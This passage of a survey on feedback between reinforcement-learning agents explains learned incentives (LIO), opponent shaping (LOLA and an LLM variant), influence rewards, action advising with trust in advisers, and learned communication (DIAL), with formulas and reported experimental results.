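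LIO therefore applies the cost only to the incentive function and trains the policy as if paying were free. The giver trains its incentive function to maximise $J_i - \lambda L_i$, where $L_i$ is the discounted total of its payments in the first episode and $\lambda$ is a weight. Yang and colleagues found the results sensitive to $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is too large, payments shrink to zero before any agent has learned from them, and if it is zero, agents may make useless payments. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.0001 in their largest game. In the Escape Room they set it to 1 but gave the cost a learning rate one tenth of that used for the rest of the objective.

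These incentives are thus closer to free gifts than to zero-sum ones, but LIO has some protection against the risk of free gifts. It trains each incentive function only on the giver's environment reward, so training doesn't encourage the function to reward behaviour that doesn't help with the task.

### Results in three games

The Prisoner's Dilemma is simple enough for a proof. In Yang and colleagues' version, mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. Defecting is always worth 1 more than cooperating. If the giver pays $\eta_C$ for cooperation and $\eta_D$ for defection, one update changes the receiver's probability of cooperating in proportion to

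$$\eta_C - \eta_D - 1.$$

The other agent's cooperation is worth 2 to the giver whatever the giver does, so each of the giver's updates raises $\eta_C$ and lowers $\eta_D$. Eventually $\eta_C - \eta_D$ exceeds 1 and the receiver starts to learn cooperation. Both agents influence each other this way, so they converge to mutual cooperation. Unlike the unconditional gifts in the Stag Hunt, a reward tied to a particular action can create a new equilibrium.

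The proof leaves out the penalty for giving incentives, and the experiment also set $\lambda$ to zero. In 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to the best joint reward of −2. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the ordinary learner cooperated while the LIO agent gave it incentives and defected, and their joint reward was near −3.

In the Escape Room, LIO agents came close to the best possible total reward, which is 9 with two players and 8 with three (where two must pull the lever). Ordinary learners ended with negative totals. Agents with a "give reward" action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. With LIO, agents that ended up at the lever received incentives for pulling it and almost none for other actions.

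The largest test was Cleanup, in which apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects and nothing for cleaning. In five runs on each of two maps, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other picked apples and rewarded the cleaner. The two agents collected far more than ordinary learners, which competed for the apples, and approached the score of a central program that trained both agents on their joint reward.

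Yang and colleagues also tested what the apple-picker had learned to reward by pairing it with scripted partners at intervals during training. At 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, it gave much more reward to a partner that cleaned successfully than to one that fired its cleaning beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded misses. By then its real partner rarely missed, so the incentive function may have stopped distinguishing misses from successful cleaning because it had too few examples of misses. The classifier in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments may have failed in a similar way once bad behaviour became rare.

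### What the giver must know, and whom it serves

The basic version of LIO gives each agent exact access to the others' parameters and gradients. In a decentralised version, the giver fits a model of each receiver's policy to its observed actions and uses the model to predict the receiver's next update. This version also solved the Escape Room, though more slowly. It still needs the receiver's observations and rewards, or good estimates of them, and assumes that the receiver learns by reinforcement. Yang and colleagues argue that anyone in a position to give sensible incentives would have this information anyway, which seems optimistic for agents that belong to different owners. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) lists full observability among LIO's assumptions, and adds that the incentive function needs enough experience and time to adapt. Its own method returns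 to local exchanges between pairs of agents.

LIO also assumes a channel through which agents can give each other rewards. The receiver can't refuse these rewards, and its learning rule treats them exactly like reward from the task, so whoever controls the channel can directly influence what the receiver learns.

The giver pursues only its own return, which can leave the receiver worse off. In a one-sided Escape Room, one agent could only pull the lever and the other could only give incentives and leave. The pair came close to the best total of 9, but the lever-puller's average reward, incentives included, was below the zero it would have received by doing nothing. Yang and colleagues explain that later incentives need not cover the penalty for pulling, because once early incentives have established the habit and the receiver explores less, it may never rediscover that staying put is better.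 An evaluation that reported only the group's reward would not show this loss. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others.

### Shaping others through actions

An agent can also influence what others learn without giving them rewards, by taking their learning into account when it chooses its own actions. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the other agent is a potential partner. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, LOLA. LOLA agents send no signal, so the method falls outside inter-agent feedback, but its calculation is closely related to LIO's.

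An ordinary learner raises its value $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ as though the other agent's parameters $\theta_2$ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead raises $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$, its value after the other agent has taken one ordinary learning step. To a first approximation, this adds a second term to its update:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta_1 \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \delta_1 \delta_2\, (\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

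Here $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the two agents' step sizes. In the new term, $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how agent 2's policy affects agent 1, and the mixed derivative measures how agent 1's policy changes the direction in which agent 2 learns.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as above, the extra term leads agents to learn tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other agent's last move. An agent no longer gains by defecting against such a partner. With exact gradients, 81% of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat and averaged a reward of −1.06 per step, while ordinary learners averaged −1.98. In the Coin game, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the other agent's parameters from its behaviour.

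LOLA can also benefit an ordinary learner that faces it. Two ordinary learners scored −1.99 each. When one of them switched to LOLA, it scored −1.28 and the other rose to −1.54. Two LOLA agents did best, with −1.04 each.

When two agents both use LOLA, each mispredicts the other because it treats the other as an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since agents try to shape others without adapting to being shaped. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to converge to the same behaviour. *LOQA* (2024) describes that paper's remedy as a blend of LOLA and a more stable learning rule.

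A LOLA agent has to shape others with the same actions it uses to do the task, while a LIO agent can shape them through the rewards it gives, which leaves its actions free for the task. LOLA also relies on a prediction of the other agent's update, whereas LIO measures the result after the receiver has learned. Measuring afterward helped in the one-sided Escape Room, where a version of LIO that used a single episode for both steps left the giver with less reward and gave away more than necessary. LOLA with an added "give reward" action solved that game in only 2 of 20 runs. However, LOLA can also be used in the many settings where agents have no way to give each other rewards.

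### Shaping between language models

Neither method transfers easily to language models, since differentiating through another model's update would take a lot of compute even with access to it. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried a slower approach in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that needs no knowledge of the other agent's learning rule. Two copies of Gemma 2, a small language model with two billion parameters, played simple games by answering with one token per move. The ordinary learner updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, to maximise its total reward over all of them, and its prompt included a running count of each outcome. The shaper could thus learn that a move that lowers its reward now changes the other agent's behaviour in later episodes.

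| Game | Two ordinary learners, each | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, shaper prefers mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper cooperated enough at first to keep its opponent cooperating, then slowly withdrew its cooperation. The opponent earned a tenth of what it would have earned from mutual defection. In the Stag Hunt, where the agents' interests align, the same method tripled both agents' rewards.

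The last row shows how much the outcome depends on the shaper's goal. Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until it was the shaper's best outcome (so its 5.88 is on a different scale), and every run ended in mutual cooperation. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both agents' payoffs, but this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its opponent defects. Rewarding one agent for the group's total payoff is therefore not enough to produce a fair result.

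These experiments used one small model and games with two moves, and the agents could not give each other rewards or talk. Larger models might be harder to exploit, or better at exploiting others. Still, the experiments show that a language model that keeps learning from its interactions can be exploited by a partner with no access to its parameters.

### Rewards for having influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the direction of the incentive. Instead of paying others to change their behaviour, an agent earns a bonus when its own action changes theirs. For agent $k$ the bonus is

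$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\;\big\|\;p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big].$$

The first distribution gives agent $j$'s action probabilities given what $k$ actually did. The second averages over everything $k$ might have done, much as COMA's baseline does. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first is from the second. Suppose $j$ has two moves and goes up with probability 0.9 after $k$'s action, but with probability 0.5 on average. The bonus is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If $j$ ignores $k$, the bonus is zero.

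In the basic version, a central program reads $j$'s policy to compute the bonus. In a second version, agents send each other symbols and earn the bonus for influential messages. In a third, each agent learns to predict the others' actions and computes the bonus itself. Jaques and colleagues tested all three with groups of five agents. The table compares the total group reward of each version with that of inequity aversion, an earlier method that penalises agents whose rewards differ too much from the group's.

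| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Every version performed better than ordinary learners, but each did better than inequity aversion in one game and worse in the other. In one Cleanup run, the agent with the bonus learned to move only when it was chasing an apple. Its movement therefore signaled that there were apples outside the other agents' view, and they changed course in response.

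An agent can also influence others in unhelpful ways, such as by blocking a corridor, and Jaques and colleagues accept that the basic bonus could reward uncooperative influence. They argue that messages are safer, because the listener's policy trains only on environment reward and the listener can ignore useless messages. As evidence, they found that agents that were more influenced by messages also earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Their argument depends on repeated contact, in which a speaker that misleads others loses its influence, so a lie could still work in a single encounter.

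Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, tied the bonus to what happens to the influenced agent. Agent $j$ receives

$$r_j = \sum_{k \neq j} \Big[\alpha\, \text{PI}_{j \to k} + \beta\, \text{PI}_{j \to k}\, r_k + \gamma\, \text{VI}_{j \to k}\Big].$$

$\text{PI}$ is policy influence, as in Jaques and colleagues' bonus. $\text{VI}$ is value influence, the change that $j$'s message makes to $k$'s estimate of its future reward. The reward $r_k$ combines $k$'s environment reward with a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The middle term is new, and gives $j$ a share of $k$'s reward in proportion to $j$'s influence on $k$. Under one measure of influence, $j$ loses reward if its message made $k$'s action less likely and the action turned out well.

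The test was a production game for four agents. An agent can consume an item for a reward of 1, or explore, which earns nothing immediately but eventually raises production for all agents. Exploration is certain to succeed only if at least two agents do it together. Ordinary learners got worse during training. Curious agents did better, and adding an influence reward improved their results further. The middle term gave the highest and steadiest returns, with two agents doing most of the exploring and the other two mainly consuming. The plain influence term led to the most exploration.

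Kölle and colleagues trained each agent with only one of the three terms, so they didn't test the full formula. They used one task and three random seeds. The comparison agents apparently also lacked a message channel, so some of the gain could come from the messages themselves.

### Gifts that nobody sees

An agent can reward help only if it notices the help. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) studies a task where it can't. Two agents each have a locked door, and each earns a small individual reward for opening its own. If both doors open, both agents get a larger collective reward. The agents share one key, so the first to use it must then drop it for the other. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there or never touched it.

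Nine algorithms, including COMA, which was built for credit assignment, failed to learn this task reliably. All nine earned less collective reward than agents acting at random. Agents trained with most of the specialised multi-agent methods almost entirely stopped dropping the key. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

Malenfant and Richards did not test LIO, but its design suggests that it would also do poorly. Its incentive function rewards actions that the giver observes, and here the beneficiary never sees the action it should reward. MATE's tokens might reach the right agent by chance, since they depend on the sender's own situation, but the sender would have no way to link them to the dropped key.

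When each agent's input included its own last action, simple policy-gradient learners began to earn the collective reward much more often than chance, though results varied widely between runs. The more elaborate methods still failed. Malenfant and Richards then added a correction term, inspired by LOLA, to account for the collective reward's dependence on a partner whose policy is changing. A self-correction version, which used only the agent's own policy, gave the steadiest results. LOLA itself reached a similar median success rate but was less stable, and it needs the partner's policy. Self-correction requires the agent to know in advance which part of its reward is individual and which is shared.

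## Advice about which action to take

An agent receives a reward only after it has acted, and it then has to work out which action led to the reward. In action advising, a teacher recommends an action before the student acts. The student takes that action, observes the result and learns from it as it would from an action it chose itself.

In the teacher–student framework from Torrey and Taylor's *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), the teacher is already trained and no longer learns. It observes every state the student reaches, and in at most $n$ of them it may tell the student which action it would take. Torrey and Taylor limited the advice mainly because they hoped agents would one day teach people, who have limited patience and attention. Communication between agents can also be limited, and too much advice can hold back a student that differs from its teacher.

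### Spending the budget where it matters

The simplest schedule, early advising, uses up the budget in the first $n$ states, when the student knows least. A teacher can also save its advice for states where the choice of action makes a large difference. Its own Q-values provide a measure of importance:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose Pac-Man stands at a junction, and the teacher expects 400 points from going left, 380 from going up and 50 from going right, where a ghost is waiting. The importance of this state is 400 − 50 = 350. In a corridor with two moves worth 210 and 200 points, the importance is 10. A teacher with a threshold of 200 gives advice at the junction but not in the corridor.

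If the teacher knows which action the student intends to take, it can estimate more precisely how much the student would lose without advice. Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form as $I(s,\hat a) = \max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,\hat a)$, where $\hat a$ is the intended action if known and the worst action otherwise. At the junction, a student about to go right would lose 350 points, but one about to go up would lose only 20, so the teacher can save its advice in that case.

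Torrey and Taylor tested four advising schedules: early advising, importance advising, mistake correcting and predictive advising. The last two also take into account the move the student intends to make. In mistake correcting, the student announces its move, and the teacher corrects it only if the state is important and the teacher would choose a different move. In predictive advising, the teacher predicts the move from the student's past behaviour.

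The Pac-Man teachers could give 1,000 pieces of advice in total over a student's 1,000 training games, and one well-played game takes about 2,000 moves. Importance advising usually did slightly better than early advising, and mistake correcting did better than both. Predictive advising came close to mistake correcting when the teacher guessed well. In a second task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, teachers guessed right only about half the time, and the guesses added little.

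A student can also outperform its teacher. Some Pac-Man teachers could score only about 2,600 points because they used a crude description of the game, but with the two schedules that target mistakes, they still sped up learning in students capable of 3,800. Advice helps much less if the student starts with high value estimates for every action, because it then tries all the unexplored actions before repeating the advised one.

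### Who starts the exchange

When the teacher starts the exchange, it has to watch the student constantly. A student that starts it can save its requests for when it needs help, but has to judge when that is. Omidshafiei and colleagues describe the two best-known rules for asking, which both apply the importance measure to the student's own Q-values. Under the first, the student asks when the gap between those values is large, because the state seems important. Under the second, it asks when the gap is small, because it seems unsure. A beginner that values every move at zero would always ask under the second rule and never under the first.

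In a joint arrangement, the student asks for advice and the teacher decides whether an answer is worth giving. The teacher doesn't have to watch the student all the time and can ignore unnecessary questions. The arrangement still fails if the student doesn't recognise that it needs help.

### When every agent is still learning

In a group that learns together, there may be no expert to ask. An agent's Q-values early in training are often wrong, so a large gap between them may reflect an error rather than an important state. Da Silva, Glatt and Costa (2017), in *An Advising Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, replaced the gap with a measure of experience. An agent that has visited state $s$ a total of $n(s)$ times asks for advice with probability

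$$P_{\text{ask}}(s) = (1+\upsilon)^{-\sqrt{n(s)}},$$

where $\upsilon$ sets how quickly confidence grows. With $\upsilon = 0.5$, an agent always asks in a new state, asks with probability 0.44 after four visits and with probability 0.20 after sixteen. A potential adviser answers with probability one minus the same formula, so an agent with sixteen visits answers four times in five. Each agent has one budget for asking and another for advising, and a majority vote settles disagreements. Any agent can therefore be a student in one state and a teacher in the next.

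The experiment had three simulated footballers attack a skilled goalkeeper. Agents using an adapted version of the older importance rule used up their whole advice budget on misleading advice within about 800 episodes and gained nothing. Agents using visit counts overtook ordinary learners after about 1,000 episodes and finished roughly 6% ahead.

Counting visits works only if states recur. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2019) instead used a neural network to measure how unfamiliar a state is, with encouraging results in a small grid world.

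A second problem, which experience doesn't solve, is that a good action for the adviser may be a bad one for the student. For example, two agents in a corridor might earn a reward only by reaching opposite ends. If one has learned to go left and advises its partner to do the same, both go left and neither earns anything.

### Learning when to ask and what to answer

Omidshafiei and colleagues' method, Learning to Coordinate and Teach Reinforcement (LeCTR), trains agents to give advice that suits the student. It works with two agents that both start as beginners. Each has a policy for the task, a second for asking and a third for answering. An exchange has three steps:

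1. The student's asking policy takes in its observation and Q-values, and decides whether to ask.
2. If it asks, the partner's answering policy takes in the student's observation, the student's Q-values and the partner's own Q-values for the same situation. It names one of the student's actions or declines.
3. The student carries out the advised action in place of its own and learns from the result.

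Because the answering policy is separate from the task policy, it can recommend something the teacher would never do itself, including an exploratory move.

Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents learn the task from scratch with the current advising policies. In the second, a central critic helps improve the advising policies. The student's asking policy and the teacher's answering policy receive the same reward for the student's progress, but only when they exchange advice.

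Rewarding advice with the task reward that follows it does not teach students to act well on their own. In a simple repeated game, teachers trained this way always named the best action. The team's score rose while the advice lasted, but the students did poorly without it because they had never seen the results of other actions.

Progress is hard to measure, and Omidshafiei and colleagues tried six ways. The most direct was the rise in the team's expected return after the student's update, but this was noisy and required extra games after each exchange. A cruder measure worked best, giving a reward of 1 if the student's highest Q-value exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. They suggest that this signal filters out noise.

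The table shows the average value of the final policies without advice. In the Hallway and Room games, two agents had to reach opposite goals. The teachers for early and importance advising were copies of the teammates' policies, already trained to expert level.

| Method | Repeated game | Hallway | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 2.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Early advising, expert teacher | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
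| Importance advising, expert teacher | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Advice based on visit counts | 2.49 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| LeCTR, direct measure of progress | 4.16 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| LeCTR, threshold measure | 4.52 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Expert teachers that gave too much advice did worse than no teachers. LeCTR did best everywhere with the threshold measure of progress, but with any of the other five measures it did worse than ordinary learning in the Hallway, so the method depends heavily on how the designer defines progress.

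Agents using LeCTR also learned fastest when their controls differed, so that one agent's "up" was the other's "left". In that setting, students learned nothing from importance advising, because teachers recommended actions that had a different effect for the student. When each piece of advice carried a penalty of 0.5, the agents using LeCTR settled into fixed roles, in which one gave advice and the other rarely did.

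These are small games for two agents. *Peer Learning* (Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues, 2023) found that LeCTR agents averaged a score of 15 in a larger room, while an agent learning alone averaged 46. Training LeCTR is also slow, because the agents have to relearn the task many times while the advising policies improve.

### Learning whose recommendations to trust

In LeCTR, a student has only one possible adviser. In Derstroff and colleagues' method, each agent, called a peer, asks the whole group for a suggested action, then chooses among the suggestions, including its own. All the peers start as beginners. They work in separate copies of the same environment, so they don't affect one another's results, and an action that is good for one peer is also good for the others. This removes the corridor problem, but each peer still has to decide whose advice to trust.

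Derstroff and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by trying them. Here the machines keep changing, because the peers are learning. If agent $i$ gives peer $j$ a trust score $v_j$, it follows that peer's suggestion with probability

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{v_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{v_k/\tau}}.$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature $\tau$ of 1, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.5 raises the first to 0.87. The temperature falls during training, so agents sample widely at first and favor higher scores more strongly later.

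The trust score can come from three sources. An agent can judge the suggested action with its own Q-values, although early in training it may reject good advice because those values are still inaccurate. It can also record the results of following each peer's advice, or the group can pool these records in a shared ranking. Derstroff and colleagues also tried subtracting the value the agent expected its own action to have, so that a peer gains trust only when its advice leads to a better result than that.

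On four simulated walking and running tasks, with scores scaled from 0 to 100, agents learning alone averaged 59.7. Peers that combined all three sources and subtracted their own expected value averaged 67.1. But peers that picked suggestions at random averaged 65.0, so most of the gain came from having several policies to draw on rather than from knowing which peers to trust. The full method beat solo learning on two of the four tasks and trailed it slightly on the other two.

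Trust matters more when some peers give bad advice. Derstroff and colleagues added an agent that always recommended moving away from the goal. Following this advice carried no immediate penalty, so the problem was hard to detect. The group still learned to ignore the agent and outperformed agents that learned alone. In another test, two learners were grouped with an expert and an untrained agent. They soon avoided the untrained agent and relied on the expert, then relied on each other once they had outperformed the expert.

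A trust rule can go wrong if it scores teachers badly. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) had students choose the teacher with the highest cumulative reward, and 93% of the time students chose the one with the smallest reward for reaching the goal. Mesto and Cruz attribute this to that teacher's small penalty for each step, which kept early losses low. But students rarely chose another teacher that had both a smaller penalty and a larger goal reward, so the preference may be a product of the selection rule and early luck. Even an accurate average can mislead. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that how much a teacher's scores varied relative to their average also mattered when choosing an adviser.

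In *Group-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), agents share their whole networks. Each agent uses all the networks to propose actions, and may replace its own with a better peer's. Agents therefore don't need to ask for each suggestion, but people can't give advice this way because they have no network to share.

### Passing on the reasons

Advice that only names an action applies to a single state. In *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020) let students store advice and reuse it, partly because trying an action once may not be enough to learn it in a noisy environment. But the stored advice applies only when the same state recurs, which is rare in large environments.

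In *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Campbell and colleagues (2022) also had the teacher send the reasons for its advice. They first convert the teacher's network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. The teacher then sends each recommended action with the path that led to it. For a rescue robot, the path might be "there is a victim in this room, and rubble blocks the way", and the action "clear the rubble". The student adds each path to its own tree, so it can apply the advice in any state where the answers are the same, even if other details differ. It relies on this tree less as training goes on, so it can surpass the teacher.

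The reasons also help a student reject advice that doesn't fit. In one experiment, the teacher had learned to rescue victims in a building without rubble, and the student had to work in one with rubble. In rooms with rubble, the student ignored advice whose reasons didn't mention rubble. With each of four advising schedules, students reached the best possible reward within 10,000 episodes. Networks trained from scratch, or trained in the first building and then adapted, did not reach it consistently.

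Students given explanations generally learned faster than students given advice alone on the same schedules. The effect was slight in robot football but large in Pac-Man, where ten pieces of advice were enough because every game started from the same position. In the hardest rescue task, which had 14 rooms, students given explanations reached the teacher's level in about 6,000 episodes, compared with nearly 12,000 for a method that, like LeCTR, trains the teacher by reinforcement learning. That comparison rests on a single run of the slower method, which took about a hundred times as long to compute.

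### Why a person can take the teacher's place

Advice is the kind of feedback for which a person can most easily replace an agent as the teacher, or an agent a person. The student needs only a state and an action, and it updates in the same way whoever chose the action. Torrey and Taylor chose advice because the teacher and student need to share only a set of actions. They may learn differently, perceive the world differently and come from different companies. By contrast, a person's rewards may be on a different scale from an agent's, and people can't easily supply a list of Q-values.

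The survey *Agents Teaching Agents* (Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues, 2020) allows the teacher to be a person or a program. Researchers also use programs in place of people when they test methods meant for human advisers. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026), for instance, a program replaces the human adviser and gives advice half the time, with either 100% or 90% accuracy.

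But a person can't replace a program in every task. People can say "turn left", but they could hardly name the force for each joint of a walking robot several times a second, as the peer agents in Derstroff and colleagues' work do. People also see a screen rather than the student's exact observation, and they take time to react. Explanations would seem to suit people well. Guo and colleagues designed theirs with human students in mind, but left the question of whether people understand them to later work.

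### Bad advice, over-reliance and the cost of asking

Bad advice does direct harm because the student usually carries it out. Mesto and Cruz varied how often teachers were available and how often they were right, in a grid where the goal moved every ten episodes. With both rates at 100%, students averaged a reward of 9.23. With both at 60%, they averaged 0.45, and at 20% they averaged around −15, about the same as students with no teacher. The test was harsh because a wrong teacher always named the worst possible action, so 60% is not a general threshold.

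A student can protect itself from bad advice by estimating how reliable its adviser is. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, assume that an adviser names action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda Q(s,a)}$. When $\lambda$ is 0, the advice is random, and when $\lambda$ is large, the adviser almost always names the best action. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, an adviser with $\lambda = 1$ names them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The student keeps a probability for each possible $\lambda$ and updates these probabilities and its beliefs about the environment with every suggestion.

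In a game of chasing a hidden opponent, a student without advice scored −10.7. With a weak adviser ($\lambda = 1$), a student that followed every suggestion scored −13.7, while one that learned how reliable the adviser was scored −8.0. With a good adviser ($\lambda = 5$), the student that followed every suggestion scored −3.3, and the one that learned the adviser's reliability scored −2.8. All the advisers were simulated, and real people's errors may not follow the pattern the formula assumes.

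**Over-reliance** is harder to see because performance looks good while advice continues. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, rewards dropped sharply under almost every schedule when the advice budget ran out, though students that had received explanations tended to recover sooner. Omidshafiei and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring students without their teachers, since a score recorded while a person or an agent is still giving advice can't show what the student has learned.

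Asking for advice too often can waste requests and hurt the student's performance. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) used small language models as advisers in a grid game. A student that always asked made about 3,400 requests and did worse than one that never asked, because poor suggestions kept overriding a policy that was improving. Another student predicted what the adviser might answer and asked only when the expected benefit was large enough to justify a request. It made about 80 requests and gained 0.03 in average return on one task, but nothing on a second. A student that followed a simple schedule, making the same number of requests early in each episode, did about as well. Stronger advisers might change this result.

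A penalty for asking questions can also stop a student from asking at all. In a second game of Asmar and Kochenderfer's, where each question carried a penalty of 1, students that were unsure of the adviser's quality never asked, even when the adviser was nearly perfect, so they could not learn that the advice was worth the penalty. A student that assumed the adviser was good asked two or three times per trial and scored 11.8, compared with 10.2 without advice.

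The survey *Agents Teaching Agents* warns that human advisers tire of watching a learner and then teach less well. Methods for language-model agents reduce this burden by asking for advice less often. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), a software-writing agent receives advice once every five actions, which makes training faster but weakens the adviser's influence. In *When and What to Teach* (2026), a web-browsing agent first attempts each task alone, and the method may call a teacher only if the agent fails. The teacher then performs the whole task, and the student can learn by comparing the two attempts. Nobody has to watch the student while it works, but the help comes too late to prevent the failure.

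## Messages, gradients and value estimates passed between agents

An adviser tells another agent what to do. Agents can also send messages about what they see or how good they expect a situation to be, and leave the decision to the receiver. Many of these messages aren't feedback, and people can't read most of them, which is a problem if people are to use the same channel.

### When a message counts as feedback

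A useful way to tell whether a message is feedback is to ask whether it would change if the other agent had acted differently. Suppose two robots are looking for a lost dog, and one sends "dog in the north field". This message shares an observation and would be the same whatever the other robot had done. "You have already searched that field" is feedback, because it depends on what the other robot did.

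Researchers more often apply two other tests. According to the survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents that can communicate should show positive signalling, meaning their messages relate to what they observe or do, and positive listening, meaning messages change what the listener does. A message such as "Dog in the north field" can pass both tests without being feedback.

In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) built agents that share only their observations. Each agent learns to compress its observation into a short string of symbols from which a decoder can rebuild the observation's features, and the listener has no effect on the message. In one task, two agents earned a reward of 1 for opening a red door before a blue one. Agents trained this way averaged 0.98. Agents that learned from reward what to send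 averaged 0.17, hardly better than the 0.12 of agents with no messages. Adding reward training to the compressed messages made results worse in two of three tasks and left them about the same in the third.

### Why reward teaches messages badly, and what DIAL does instead

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael et al., 2016) compared two ways to learn messages in teams with a common reward. In one of them, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), a message is just another action, and each agent learns from reward which message to send.

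A guessing game shows why it is hard for agents to learn to communicate. The speaker sees which side of a coin is up and sends one bit to the listener, who guesses the side. Both get +1 if the guess is right and −1 if it is wrong. At first the bit means nothing to the listener, so either message earns the speaker an average of zero, and the speaker has no reason to prefer one. The listener has no reason to use a bit that the speaker picks at random. Foerster and colleagues make the same argument with a slightly more complicated game.

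Their second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), connects the two networks during training:

1. The speaker sends a real number $m$, with random noise added, instead of a bit.
2. The listener takes $m$ as part of its input, estimates the Q-value of its action, and acts.
3. The training program compares the listener's estimate with the actual result. It passes the error back through the listener's network to $m$, and from there into the speaker's network.

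In a game with one decision, the speaker's parameters $\theta$ move in the direction opposite to

$$\big(Q(o, m, a) - r\big)\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial m}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta},$$

where $o$ is the listener's observation, $a$ its action and $r$ the reward. The three factors are the listener's error, the effect of the message on the listener's estimate, and the effect of the speaker's parameters on the message.

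In the coin game, suppose the listener's estimates start near zero and a higher $m$ happens to raise its estimate for "heads" and lower its estimate for "tails". When the coin shows heads, saying "heads" earns more than the listener estimated and saying "tails" earns less, so a higher $m$ would have made either estimate more accurate. When the coin shows tails, a lower $m$ would have made either estimate more accurate. The speaker therefore starts to send different numbers for heads and tails before the pair scores better than chance.

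After training, the connection disappears and each message becomes a single bit, 1 if $m$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The noise during training prepares the agents for this, because speakers learn to send values far enough from zero that noise rarely changes their sign. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 would often push a message of 0.5 below zero, but would rarely push a message of 6 that far.

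One test was a riddle about prisoners who visit a room one at a time, in random order. Each can leave a light on or off, and one of them must announce when all have visited. With three prisoners, every version of both methods found the best strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, DIAL did best when the agents shared one network, while RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. In another game, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to tell the other what it was, one bit at a time. DIAL agents invented a binary code for the digits, while RIAL agents failed to learn.

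In these games, the message carries information from speaker to listener, and feedback returns to the speaker as a gradient that shows how the message should have differed. Foerster and colleagues compare this gradient to the nonverbal cues listeners give to show whether they are following. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also calls the gradient "feedback". But it is a borderline case of inter-agent feedback, because a central program has to join the networks and carry the gradient. A person can't take the listener's place, because people can't calculate how a slightly different message would have changed their own error.

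### Neighbours that average their value estimates

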